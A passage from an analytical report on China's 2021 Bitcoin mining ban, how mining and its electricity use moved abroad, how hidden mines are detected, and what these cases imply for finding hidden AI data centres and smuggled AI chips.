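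In September the central government went further and declared all cryptocurrency transactions illegal. Ossinger and Huang (2021), in *China may finally be serious about banning cryptocurrencies*, call these statements the most unequivocal up to then. The ban on mining is still in force. A notice of 6 February 2026 replaced the one from September 2021 but still requires officials to close existing mines and refuse new ones (廖 and 夏, 2026, *中国境内虚拟货币监管新规 42 号文的解读与思考*).

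How far the hashrate fell depends on the measure. Rauchs (2021), in *Geographic shift*, puts the drop at 38% in June 2021. The lowest daily estimate, 57.47 EH/s on 27 June, was about a third of the level before the ban, but daily estimates are unreliable because they depend on how many blocks miners happen to find that day. Difficulty averages out this luck over 2,016 blocks. According to The Block's *It hasn't been this easy to mine bitcoin since January 2020* (2021), difficulty fell from 25.05 trillion in late May to 13.67 trillion in mid-July, which corresponds to a 45% fall in hashrate, from 179 to 98 EH/s. CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Records Largest Drop in History, Price Jumps* reports that the biggest single cut was nearly 28%, on 3 July, which means the previous 2,016 blocks had taken more than 19 days instead of 14.

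By early September the hashrate had risen as much as 55% from its early July level, according to Fortune's *That Bitcoin ‘hash crash’ that happened when China cracked down on mining?* (2021). It reached 193.64 EH/s on 21 December and a record 248.11 EH/s in February 2022, less than nine months after the first announcement.

### Which countries gained

China's share had been falling long before the ban. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance collected miners' locations from four pools that together had about 37% of the world's hashrate. The table's first four columns use its data. The last uses the mid-2026 estimates that Philpot reported, which come from a different source and may not be fully comparable.

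| Share of hashrate | Sept 2019 | April 2021 | August 2021 | January 2022 | Mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 75.5% | 46% | 0% | 21.1% | 12.2% |
| United States | 4.1% | 16.8% | 35.4% | 37.8% | 36.7% |
| Kazakhstan | 1.4% | 8.2% | 18.1% | 13.2% | 1.6% |
| Russia | – | 6.8% | 11.2% | 4.7% | 17.2% |

China's share of Bitcoin's hashrate fell from 75.5% to 46% in the 19 months before the restrictions, according to Rauchs (2021) in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*. Miners in China probably did not shut down many machines in that time. Difficulty in January 2020 was about the same as in July 2021, which implies a global hashrate of about 98 EH/s. China's 2019 share of that would be 74 EH/s, and 46% of the 179 EH/s of May 2021 is 82 EH/s. Most of the growth happened elsewhere, so the ban sped up a shift that was already under way.

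The pools locate miners by their internet addresses, which miners can disguise. In the August 2021 data, Germany and Ireland each had more than 4% of the world's mining, although the Cambridge researchers knew of hardly any mines there. China's recorded share rose from zero in August to 22% in September, too fast for miners to have built hidden sites. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining – an (un)surprising resurgence?* (2022) suggests that many Chinese miners had never stopped and had been connecting through foreign servers. Other countries' August shares are therefore probably too high.

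### Why miners could move so quickly

The difficulty adjustment raised the income of everyone who kept mining. With difficulty down 45%, each unit of hashrate earned 1 ÷ 0.55, or about 1.8 times as many bitcoins as in May. Just after the July cut, miners worldwide shared 900 new bitcoins a day, each worth $34,738, and the network's hashrate was about 103,000 PH/s. That gives a hashprice of

900 × $34,738 ÷ 102,800 PH/s ≈ $304 per PH/s per day

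or nine to ten times the level of mid-2026, which was in the low $30s. Even an Antminer S9 from 2016 could cover its electricity at up to 13 cents per kWh, and an S19 Pro from 2020 could do so at up to 42 cents. Almost any country with spare power was good enough.

The machines were also easy to move. They needed little beyond electricity and cooling air, and many mines were built in shipping containers. Chinese miners already moved every year between Xinjiang, which had coal power in the dry season, and Sichuan, which had cheap hydropower in the rainy season. During the 2020 rainy season, Sichuan's share of Chinese mining rose from 14.9% to 61.1%, while Xinjiang's fell from 55.1% to 9.6%.

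Many miners had also begun expanding abroad before the ban. Danni Zheng, a vice president of the Chinese company BIT Mining, told Bloomberg that the firm had already decided to build mines in the United States and Kazakhstan, and that manufacturers were delivering machines that overseas buyers had ordered early in the year. A miner surnamed Li, quoted in an AFP report in Deccan Herald, had moved to Kazakhstan in 2018 for its cheaper power, and in June 2021 was helping friends export several thousand machines. Miners wanted stable rules as well as cheap power, and fDi Intelligence notes that they favoured places with governments friendly to cryptocurrency.

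Moving the machines took some time and money. The newest ones cost up to $12,000 each and broke easily if shaken, according to Gadgets 360, and owners had to choose between air and sea freight. At July's hashprice, a 100 TH/s machine earned about $30 a day. If a ship took a month longer than a plane, the owner would lose about $900 in revenue, or $800 after subtracting the cost of the electricity the machine would have used. Air freight was worthwhile if it added less than $800 to the shipping cost. Either way, freight cost little compared with the income lost by leaving the machine idle for months.

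### Where the move stalled

Some owners lost their machines. Alex Loh, who ran mines in China, told Bloomberg that local authorities seized about 3,000 of his machines in Inner Mongolia, and that something similar happened at a 120-megawatt site in Sichuan in which he had a stake (*Bitcoin miners pivot to South-East Asia after China crackdown*, The Star, 2024).

Space was a wider problem. The Russian hosting company BitRiver told the Financial Times that the market had gone from lacking equipment to lacking places to put it, as Mott reports in *China's Crypto Miners Sent Rigs to US, Canada, Russia*. When space is scarce, a host wants the machines that earn the most from each kilowatt of its power supply. With E again standing for joules per terahash, this is

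revenue per kilowatt per day = hashprice ÷ E

When mining revenue was $304 a day per petahash per second, an S19 Pro earned about $10 a day for each kilowatt and an S9 earned $3. The S9's revenue covered the cost of its electricity almost anywhere, but it could not compete with newer machines for space at mining sites. The Rio Times reports that moving S9s to the United States was not profitable. Some of the older machines went to Paraguay and Venezuela, where power was cheap.

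The Financial Times found that 14 large mining companies had moved more than 2 million machines out of China, and that another 700,000 were in storage because they were faulty or not worth shipping. The first number looks too high. The newspaper's country totals, as listed by Notebookcheck, were 205,000 machines for Russia, 87,849 for Kazakhstan and 87,200 for the United States, or about 380,000 altogether. BitRiver also estimated that Russia had received 1.8 million machines, but ForkLog's *Russia receives applications to host 1.8 million miners* describes the same number as requests for space. If the Financial Times counted those requests, most of its 2 million were machines whose owners were still looking for a site. Even if all 1.8 million were S9s, which run at about 14 TH/s each, they would have produced 25 EH/s. Russia's entire reported hashrate was 13.6 EH/s in August 2021 and 8.7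 EH/s the following January.

New machines probably contributed more to the American boom than machines from China did. American hashrate rose by 45 EH/s between June 2021 and January 2022, and the 87,200 machines in the Financial Times count would have supplied less than 9 EH/s of that even if each ran at 100 TH/s. One mining executive told The Information in 2021 that his company alone would add 100,000 new machines of that speed in North America within a year. Much of the mining therefore moved without the machines that had done it in China. Space for AI chips would be even scarcer after a ban, because they need cooling and networks that mining sheds lack.

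### How much electricity use moved to the United States

The most detailed estimate comes from three economists in Singapore, George, Han and Salvo (2026), in *The Challenge of Regulating Dirty New Industries*. They used difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in places affected by a policy with the change in other places:

effect of the ban = (after − before in mining provinces) − (after − before in other provinces)

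The subtraction removes the effect of anything that changed everywhere, such as the recovery from COVID-19. It works only if both groups would have followed the same path without the ban. George and colleagues compared Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Sichuan and Yunnan with China's other 27 provinces from January 2018 to July 2023, adjusting for weather, season and each province's own trend. Electricity use in the two groups had moved in parallel before the ban.

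Researchers found that the ban cut electricity use by 1,170 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a month in each mining province, or 5%. The total monthly cut of 4,679 GWh is 0.59% of China's consumption, about as much as Portugal uses in a month. Fossil fuel generation in these provinces fell by 3,812 GWh a month, while wind and solar generation barely changed.

One study compared Chinese exports of cryptocurrency-mining equipment with exports of similar goods, to mining countries and to others, before and after the ban. Exports of mining equipment to the mining countries rose 30% relative to the similar goods. American imports of mining equipment rose 58% relative to comparable products, and within the United States the equipment went mainly to states that already had large mines.

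George and colleagues then measured electricity use in Texas, Georgia, New York, Kentucky and California. It rose by 416 GWh a month per state relative to the rest of the country, and all of the increase came from businesses. Fossil-fuel plants generated most of the extra power. In the mining states, coal plants older than the median ran 1.8 hours longer a day, although such plants were generating less elsewhere. Combining the data from both countries in one model, they estimated leakage to the United States at 31% for electricity and 37% for fossil generation.

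### Testing the estimate

The published leakage rates seem to contain an arithmetical mistake. In the joint model, one term (+419 GWh) is the change in US mining states relative to other states. A second term (−1,692 GWh) is the difference between that change and the corresponding change in China's mining provinces. George and colleagues treat the second term as the whole Chinese fall. But the change relative to other Chinese provinces is the sum of the two terms, −1,273 GWh, which is close to the fall of 1,170 GWh they found using Chinese data alone. Using this smaller fall raises the leakage rates considerably.

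| Monthly change (GWh) | China's four mining provinces | Five American mining states | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity, as published | −6,768 | +2,094 | 31% |
| Electricity, corrected | −5,094 | +2,094 | 41% |
| Electricity, separate models | −4,679 | +2,078 | 44% |
| Fossil generation, as published | −5,684 | +2,130 | 37% |
| Fossil generation, corrected | −3,980 | +2,130 | 54% |
| Fossil generation, separate models | −3,812 | +2,056 | 54% |

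All of these figures have wide margins of error. The 95% range for the change in each Chinese province runs from a fall of about 2,500 GWh to a slight rise. Sichuan, the busiest mining province in the rainy season, shows no fall. George and colleagues suspect that some of its miners switched to small dams off the main grid. The largest falls were in Inner Mongolia and Yunnan, which also rationed power to heavy industry in 2021 to meet energy targets. The study adjusts for official warnings about those targets, but Inner Mongolia was not among the nine provinces warned in June 2021.

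Still, the Chinese total is plausible. A fall of 4,679 GWh a month is a constant 6.4 gigawatts, or 78 J/TH across China's 82 EH/s. A fleet of many S9s at 98 J/TH and some newer machines would average about that, and people mining other currencies used power too.

The American total is harder to believe. George and colleagues estimate that the ban added 21.6 EH/s to American mining by January 2022. If those machines alone accounted for the extra 2,078 GWh a month, or 2.8 gigawatts, they would have used 132 J/TH, more than an S9. The electricity data run until July 2023, so they include another 18 months of mining growth, but probably also demand unrelated to mining. California accounts for 759 GWh of the monthly increase, and George and colleagues found no press reports of large mines there. Its businesses used more power while its homes used less, as one would expect if people were returning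 to offices after the pandemic. When George and colleagues reclassified California as a non-mining state, the estimated increase across the other four states was about 1,250 GWh a month, roughly a quarter of the corrected Chinese fall.

Texas also had a growing oil industry, new data centres and a rising population. Adjusting for weather, lockdowns, night-time lighting and the state's earlier trend removes some of these effects, but perhaps not all.

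The price of Bitcoin is another possible cause. Komaromi, Grinberg and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Crypto Mining?*, a working paper from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), found that the median country's imports of mining hardware grew 43% in 2021. Bitcoin's average price roughly quadrupled between 2020 and 2021, and their model attributes nearly all of the rise in the median country's imports above trend to prices and other global conditions. George and colleagues' method removes the effect of a boom that affects all countries equally. But Komaromi and colleagues also found that booms are stronger where power is cheap and the climate is cool, as is often the case in established mining countries, so a price boom could look like an effect of the ban. The IMF model, in turn, has no term for the ban and may attribute some of its effect to the price.

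The customs data also cover much more than mining. The two Chinese export codes in the Singapore study cover computer processing units in general and computer parts. The American code for mining machines is a catch-all category for electrical devices. American imports under that code grew by $209 million a month, of which only $39 million came directly from China. George and colleagues suggest that some of the rest was Chinese goods sent through other countries. Komaromi and colleagues used a partly different set of codes and found that 32% of mainland China's exports under those codes went to Hong Kong, mostly for re-export. Their data also leave out trade in second-hand machines, which a ban should increase.

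Other gaps make the leakage estimate too low. It covers only the United States, although Kazakhstan's hashrate more than doubled in the months after the ban. The study's cross-country comparison also lacked monthly electricity data for Kazakhstan, Russia and Iran. The data end in July 2023, so they don't show what happened as foreign sites grew. Leakage to the United States seems to have been between a quarter and a half in the first two years, with additional leakage to other countries.

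The share of machines that moved could be very different from these percentages. A machine waiting in a Russian warehouse has moved but uses no electricity, and a miner in Texas may have replaced a Chinese S9 with new equipment. One EH/s of S9s draws 98 megawatts, while one EH/s of S19 Pros draws 30. If miners in Texas replaced a closed Chinese mine's S9s with S19 Pros of equal total hashrate, leakage would be 100% in hashrate, 31% in electricity and zero in machines moved. Compute governance is concerned with computation, so the electricity figures probably understate the leakage that matters for it.

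### Kazakhstan's boom and decline

Kazakhstan had cheap coal power, a border with Xinjiang and a welcoming government. Its hashrate rose from about 11 EH/s in June 2021 to a peak of 27.31 EH/s in October. The Financial Times count of 87,849 machines sent there covers just two companies, BitFuFu with 80,000 and BIT Mining with 7,849. Even at 100 TH/s each, those machines would account for only about half of the increase, so many other machines must have arrived or started up.

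At 50 J/TH, a reasonable guess for a mixture of old and new machines, the October hashrate would have drawn about 1.4 gigawatts, roughly a tenth of Kazakhstan's average demand. The grid could not meet that much new demand within a few months. The mining company Xive shut down in November. Fortune (2021) reported that Xive's Bekbau had claimed some miners were leaving for Russia and the United States because the power supply was unreliable, though the company did not immediately reply to the magazine. A week-long internet shutdown during unrest in January 2022 stopped many of the remaining miners. The government also raised taxes on mining and began to pursue unregistered miners. According to Forkast, BitFuFu, which had shipped its machines from China only the year before, moved its hosting servers on to North America.

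Kazakhstan never banned mining, but it lost most of its share. By mid-2026 its miners had about 15 EH/s, and it had dropped out of the ten largest mining countries for the first time in Philpot's series. Philpot attributes the decline to years of electricity rationing, a rule that makes miners sell their coins through the country's financial centre, and action against illegal mines. This suggests that a neighbouring country can absorb relocated computing only until its spare electricity runs out, and that its government may then impose its own restrictions. AI data centres would put the same kind of strain on a small grid, although their owners have more money to build power plants. Kazakhstan's president has since signed a decree that offers tax exemptions and provides for gas-powered mining, which could bring some miners back in 2027.

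## Mining that continued under bans, and how it is detected

Mining in China almost certainly never stopped. Cambridge Judge Business School's data from mining pools showed none there just after the ban, but about 40 EH/s by January 2022. Philpot estimates that China had 12.2% of global hashrate in the third quarter of 2026, or about 115 EH/s, behind only the United States and Russia.

That 115 EH/s is about 40% more computing than China's miners did just before the ban, when they had roughly 82 EH/s, but it probably uses less than half as much electricity. At 23.7 J/TH, the average for the world's machines at the end of 2024, 115 EH/s draws 2.7 gigawatts, whereas George and colleagues found that the ban had cut demand by about 6.4 gigawatts. The ban looks like a partial success at saving electricity but a disappointment at reducing computing, because hidden mines gain as much from better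 machines as legal ones do.

### What the bans left running

No public data show where in China the machines are. According to Miner Weekly's *Bitcoin's Shadow Hash in Xinjiang, China* (2025), people who supply mining machines repeatedly pointed to Xinjiang, and anonymous posts described police raids there that took hundreds of thousands of machines. Nobody has confirmed the raids. Philpot also attributes China's recent decline to enforcement in Xinjiang. China's estimated hashrate fell by about a fifth between late 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, from 145 to 115 EH/s, while the world's fell by about a tenth. This is consistent with enforcement, but low hashprice caused most of the worldwide decline, and it would have reduced mining in China more if the machines there were older than average.

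Iran allows mining only under licence, but its state power company, Tavanir, has had trouble with unlicensed miners for years. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, collected official figures on hidden electricity users from several countries. Tavanir's chief executive said that officials had seized 240,000 machines in three years, and a deputy estimated that about 700,000 were still running, using about 2,000 megawatts. At that pace, seizing the rest would take almost nine years, even if no machines were added.

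Tavanir's estimate is hard to reconcile with Philpot's, which gives Iran about 9 EH/s at the start of 2026. Miners using 2,000 megawatts would produce only 9 EH/s if their machines used 222 J/TH, more than twice as much as an S9 from 2016. At an S19 Pro's 30 J/TH, the same power would give about 67 EH/s. Even allowing for different dates, one of the estimates must be wrong by a large factor. A power company that is short of electricity has a reason to blame illegal miners, and an American data provider may have little data on a country under sanctions. Philpot's figure for Iran has been about 2 EH/s since American and Israeli strikes damaged its energy infrastructure in late February 2026.

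Venezuela's hashrate rose from about 5 to 6 EH/s in the same quarter that the government reaffirmed a total ban on mining, on 7 May 2026. Philpot cites a specialist on the country who says the state runs the vast majority of Venezuelan mining. Its mines use power that the national grid can't carry to customers, while officials pursue private miners who draw on the residential grid. A government can enforce a ban strictly against everyone except itself, and outsiders who rely on its enforcement figures would not see its own mining. An international agreement on AI would face this problem with any government that both enforced the rules and wanted to break them.

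### How researchers locate miners

Bitcoin's worldwide hashrate is public, but blocks don't record where they were mined, so researchers depend on the internet addresses that mining pools see. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Methodology*, each participating pool adds up its members' hashrate by country and sends Cambridge only the totals, not the addresses. Cambridge then combines the pools' totals and applies the resulting country shares to the whole network.

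This method works if the pools are typical and the addresses match the machines' real locations. Only three or four pools took part, with between 32% and 38% of the world's hashrate, and most were headquartered in China at first. Miners can also connect through a server somewhere else. This distorted one pool's figures for the Chinese province of Zhejiang so much that the researchers divided Zhejiang's hashrate among other provinces.

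Miners lose very little money by connecting to a distant server, although the Cambridge researchers argue that the distortion is usually moderate because the delay in messages costs miners money. When someone finds a new block, a miner whose messages take an extra 0.2 seconds to reach the pool and return wastes about 0.2 seconds of work. Blocks arrive every 600 seconds on average, so the loss is 0.2 ÷ 600, or 0.03% of revenue. For one Antminer S21 XP at December 2026 prices, that is less than a fifth of a cent a day. Most miners use nearby servers because they have no reason to hide their location. A ban gives them a reason, so the data are least reliable under a ban, when a government most needs them.

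Cambridge's map has no data for any month after January 2022. The main replacement comes from Luxor, the mining services company Philpot works for. Hashrate Index's *Top 10 Bitcoin Mining Countries of 2026* (2026) describes the estimates as a weighted blend of pool data, sales of mining machines and the spread of firmware. Luxor runs a pool, trades machines and sells firmware, so it can get all three kinds of data from its own business. It probably knows most about the countries where it has customers.

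Estimates of the American share of mining differ widely by method. Cambridge Judge Business School's 2024 survey of mining firms found 75.4% of the reported hashrate in the United States, whereas Luxor's estimates since late 2025 have been between 36% and 38%. The gap is smaller than it looks because the surveyed firms had only 48% of the world's hashrate, so their American machines alone made up 0.754 × 0.48, or 36%, of the world total. For Luxor's figure to have been right in 2024 as well, the survey must have reached nearly every miner in the United States and missed most miners elsewhere. Cambridge does say that its sample over-represents the United States and under-represents Russia. Still, the American share was probably somewhat above 36% in 2024.

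Both methods rely on information that companies choose to share, and the companies that share it tend to have little to fear. A voluntary register of AI chips would have the same weakness. It could describe large cloud companies quite well and still reveal nothing about the few owners a government was worried about. Reports are more useful when officials can compare them with records kept by someone else, most obviously power companies.

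### How power companies find hidden mines

Malaysia's national power company, TNB, has run one of the largest campaigns against illegal mining. The deputy prime minister told parliament in November 2025 that TNB had found illegal mining at 14,489 premises since 2020 and had lost 5.14 billion ringgit, about $1.2 billion, to miners stealing electricity. TNB looks for sudden rises in demand, checks meters for tampering and has trialled meters on the transformers that supply whole neighbourhoods. Its smart meters detected 5,133 thefts of all kinds between 2021 and 2025, so they can have found at most about a third of the mining cases.

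Parshall's other cases show which detection signals have worked. Parshall includes cannabis farms because they use about as much power as a small AI cluster.

| Place | What officials found | Average power | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 106 mines | 236 kW per mine | Not reported |
| Jiangsu, China | 4,502 internet addresses used for mining | 2.4 kW per address | Traffic to mining pools |
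| Dagestan, Russia | About 900 machines in two villages | 3.6 kW per machine | Fall in demand when engineers cut the internet |
| Chelan County, United States | 28 unauthorised mines by early 2018 | Not reported | Long spells of high electricity use |
| British Columbia, Canada | Cannabis farms, perhaps 3,000 to 4,800 at the peak | 20–32 kW of lighting per farm | Smart meters, later comparisons along power lines |

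Officials in Kazakhstan said they had seized more than 67,000 devices and that daily electricity consumption had fallen by 600 megawatt-hours. That is only 0.37 kW per device, about a tenth of what a modern mining machine draws, so most of the devices were probably idle or much smaller. In Jiangsu, about a fifth of the mining addresses belonged to public bodies, universities or companies whose computers criminals had taken over. The security company Qihoo 360 counted about 109,000 mining addresses active each day across China in November 2021. If each drew as much power as the average Jiangsu address, together they would draw 0.26 gigawatts, whereas 40 EH/s would need about 2 gigawatts at 50 J/TH. Either addresses outside Jiangsu had many more machines behind them, or traffic monitoring missed most of the big mines.

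British Columbia's power company, BC Hydro, has the best evidence that a whole grid can be searched. Before it installed smart meters it recorded between 430 and 594 thefts a year, perhaps a tenth of the farms that were stealing. It later compared the power entering each local line with what customers' meters recorded:

unexplained load = power entering the line − metered use − normal losses

BC Hydro reports that its smart-meter programme as a whole reduced theft by more than 80%. Most of that reduction came before the line-by-line comparison was ready, so simpler analysis of the meters accounts for much of it. The comparison also detects only unpaid electricity use. An AI company would presumably pay its bills, so Chelan County is the closer precedent. Many of the miners there were paying customers, and the utility noticed them by how much electricity they used.

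The Dagestan test works because a mining machine stops when it loses contact with its pool. An AI cluster could continue a training run without the internet, so the same test might not detect it.

Searching meter records also exposes people who have done nothing wrong. Sacramento's utility gave police lists of heavy users 90 times, according to filings in a lawsuit against it, and its threshold fell from 7,000 to 2,800 kWh a month between 2014 and 2023. A 16-chip AI cluster uses nearly seven times as much as the 2023 threshold, so a search for AI could leave most homes out.

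### What would reveal an AI data centre

Large AI sites are much easier to find than large mines, mainly because of their cooling. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains that chillers big enough for such a site are hard to hide, and that analysts can estimate its capacity within fairly narrow margins by combining satellite images with permits and hardware specifications. Analysts can also use the images to correct company claims. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared images with announcements for xAI's Colossus site in Memphis and a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, and found inconsistencies at both.

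Satellite detection stops working below about 10 megawatts. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares several ways of finding sites of different sizes. A site with 10,000 H100s needs cooling towers or large water chillers, which look out of place on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 can use the same air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The satellite evidence comes from a single image classifier by the researcher Joshua Clymer, which recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in a small test but missed all four of the smaller ones.

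A limit in megawatts also allows more computing every year. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) estimates that Google's site in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 megawatts, and projects 904,000 on 395 megawatts in the third quarter of 2028. At those ratios, a 10-megawatt site would have about 8,400 H100-equivalents in 2026 and 22,900 in 2028. If satellite detection does not improve in that time, each undetected building will therefore have nearly three times as much computing power as one using the same electricity in 2026.

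Electricity records cover smaller sites, but a utility can see only how much power a site draws, not what the power is for. A constant 10 megawatts could be a smelter, a paper mill or one of the 137 cryptocurrency mines that American officials have identified. Parshall estimates that a cluster of 16 H100s draws about 26 kW including cooling, as much as 20 American homes. The best clue is the load factor, which is average demand divided by peak demand. Most businesses close at night and have a load factor of about 0.5, while an AI cluster that runs day and night has one close to 1. In one sample of 796 large buildings, only six had a typical monthly load factor above 0.9. If that rate held for all 492,000 or so American buildings of that size, inspectors would have about 3,700 to check. A model of the national building stock suggests they would have fewer than ten.

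Parshall also tried to detect AI training from the rhythm of its power use. The signal showed up in real grid recordings, but false alarms were far more common than standard theory predicted. One false alarm a day on each of America's 200,000 local power lines would mean six million a month, so for now only the simple measures are useful.

Chip purchases don't depend on the size of the building. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, Koopmanschap and Barten report, and it has identified the sites of about 15%. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million are in Chinese hands and the rest belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Knowing a chip's owner doesn't reveal its location, and neither reveals who uses it. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reports that Epoch AI may be missing many sites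 below 100 megawatts, and that AI companies sometimes rent sites under secret deals.

Staff can reveal sites that instruments miss. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, list whistleblowers, leaks and official interviews among the sources available within a year. Small sites need fewer people, but a project spread over many of them still needs a good number. Parshall expects each 16-chip cluster to need about one repair visit a year, so 130 clusters would occupy one or two technicians, and electricians and building staff might also notice something. Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that a data centre is unmistakable from the inside, so inspection is the natural way to settle a doubtful case.

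### How large a hidden AI project could be

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to conceal them, but they can't rule out concealed sites with between 10,000 and 100,000. Under Parshall's assumptions about chip use, 100,000 H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁷ operations, 50 times the estimate for GPT-4, in about five months.

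The number of chips that nobody has traced gives an upper limit on hidden computing power. It is estimated at around a million after researchers have identified the owners who are easier to find. This limits the total better than it limits any single site. By Scher and Thiergart's figure of 130 megawatts per 100,000 H100s, a million H100s would need 1.3 gigawatts.

A second estimate comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a deal between the United States and China to slow AI development. Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote the group's estimate that a competent Chinese effort, begun a year before the deal, could secretly obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous proof. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later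 discovery. That amount falls within the range only if the world total is above 100 million, so the estimate assumes a future with far more chips than today. The group says its members disagreed about this part of the scenario and remain very uncertain.

Parshall asks how many inspections it would take to find a secret training run in the United States. Clusters that share an electricity meter with a much larger user don't stand out in the records, so inspectors would have to visit possible sites at random. The number of visits needed over two years is

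visits = N × [1 − (1 − g)^(1/S)] ÷ d

where N is the number of places large enough to contain such a cluster, S the number of clusters in the run, g the desired chance of finding at least one, and d the chance that a visit to the right place succeeds. About 235,000 American sites could contain a 16-chip cluster. A run of 10²⁶ operations would need 131 clusters, so a 95% chance of finding one takes about 5,300 visits, or 2,650 a year, if no visit fails. The table gives the results for other sizes, also at 95%.

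| Operations in the training run | 16-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | 2,048-chip clusters needed | Inspections a year | Inspections a year if cluster size is unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ | 13 | 24,112 | 1 | 329 | 39,966 |
| 10²⁶ | 131 | 2,649 | 1 | 329 | 6,748 |
| 10²⁷ | 1,313 | 267 | 12 | 77 | 804 |

Bigger runs are easier to find because they need more clusters. By the same formula, a run of GPT-4's estimated size would need about 26 small clusters, and detecting it would take some 13,000 inspections a year. American workplace safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year, and Parshall takes this as a sign that the task is manageable.

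That comparison is a little generous. The 5,300 visits for a run of 10²⁶ operations would find about three clusters, so more than 99.9% of the inspected businesses would have nothing to do with AI, and they might not tolerate the inspections for long. If inspectors recognised a hidden cluster only half the time, they would need twice as many visits. Parshall leaves out clusters that run on off-grid power and assumes that the authorities can trust their own grid data. That assumption is reasonable for a government looking for private offenders, but much less so for foreign inspectors in a country whose government is the offender, as the Venezuelan case suggests.

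Inspectors looking for a secret training run would have one advantage over TNB. Malaysia's 14,489 illegal mines each earned money independently, so closing one did not affect the others. The clusters in a training run have to work together, so finding one would at least prove that the run existed and give investigators people to question. Inspectors would lose this advantage once training ended, because a hidden cluster that only runs a finished model can work alone, as a mine does, and finding it would not help them find others.

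## How AI computing moves between countries

Even if a government could find every AI chip on its territory, computing could still move abroad. Chinese miners moved abroad within months in 2021 because their machines needed little besides power and air, and because machines that were still running earned more as others went offline. Since October 2022, American export controls have given Chinese AI developers a similar reason to look abroad. Some have bought smuggled chips, and others have rented chips in foreign data centres. A company facing a ban at home could also build a data centre in another country, but that takes much longer.

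### Shipping the chips

The Antminer S19, a common Bitmain machine in 2021, weighs 14.35 kg and makes 95 trillion guesses a second. The table compares it with an Nvidia server holding eight H100 chips and with the GB200 NVL72, a rack that connects 72 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips so that they work almost as one processor. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* gives the rack's power draw.

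| | Antminer S19 | Eight-chip H100 server | GB200 NVL72 rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 14.35 kg | About 130 kg | About 1,360 kg |
| Output | 95 TH/s | 8 H100-equivalents | About 180 H100-equivalents |
| Power | 3.25 kW | About 10 kW | 145 kW |
| Price | Up to $12,000 in 2021 | $200,000 or more | About $3 million |
| Price per kilogram | $840 | $1,500 | $2,200 |
| Cooling | Its own fans | Fans and chilled air | Liquid piped to the chips |
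| Connections | An ordinary internet line | Fast links to other servers | Fast links inside the rack and to other racks |

Weight is hardly an obstacle to moving AI hardware between countries. Racks with 100,000 H100-equivalents weigh about 760 tonnes, which a large cargo plane could carry in seven or eight loads. At $10 a kilogram, flying one rack costs $13,600, less than 0.5% of its price.

The rack is much harder to use after it arrives. Forty-four S19s draw about as much power as one rack, but a miner could run them in any ventilated shed. The rack needs coolant pipes, a floor that can bear more than a tonne in a small space and, for large training runs, fast links to hundreds of other racks. An eight-chip server is easier to use because it can run in an ordinary air-cooled server room. The chips in the main American smuggling case, Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200, are all available in eight-chip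 servers.

AI companies also have less reason than miners to seek cheap electricity. At 4.5 cents per kWh, the median price that miners reported to the Cambridge researchers, a rack uses about $57,000 of power a year, or 2% of its price. An S19 uses about $1,280 a year, or 11% of even its peak 2021 price. Delays also cost AI owners relatively little. A rack that loses all its value over five years loses $50,000 in a month, so smuggling by slow, indirect routes can still be profitable if the buyer pays a large enough premium.

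### How many chips have reached China

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI estimated the number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the cases of chips diverted from legal supply chains that prosecutors and journalists had described, which came to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. It lowered this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to allow for undetected smuggling, and arrived at 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers inside China by the number of chips each one handled and got 700,000.

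The estimates agree fairly well, but both depend heavily on guesses. For the first, Epoch AI assumes that about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, a figure influenced by research on tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Nobody has measured the rate for chips. If it were 10%, the estimate would be two and a half times as high. The second is based on 38 to 150 sellers in 2024, each moving about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Some cases appear in both lists, so the estimates are not fully independent.

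Other researchers have reached similar figures. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank, found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' figures implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS warns that these data are patchy. Its central estimate was 140,000 smuggled chips in 2024, compared with Epoch AI's 169,000. Epoch AI estimates that the number rose to 280,000 in 2025. Their computing power rose faster, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100-equivalents, because smugglers had switched to Blackwell chips.

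Customs records can reveal possible smuggling even when no one is caught. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents. Trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third country, but a sixfold difference is hard to dismiss. China doesn't ban the sale of these chips, so importers have little reason to hide them from customs there.

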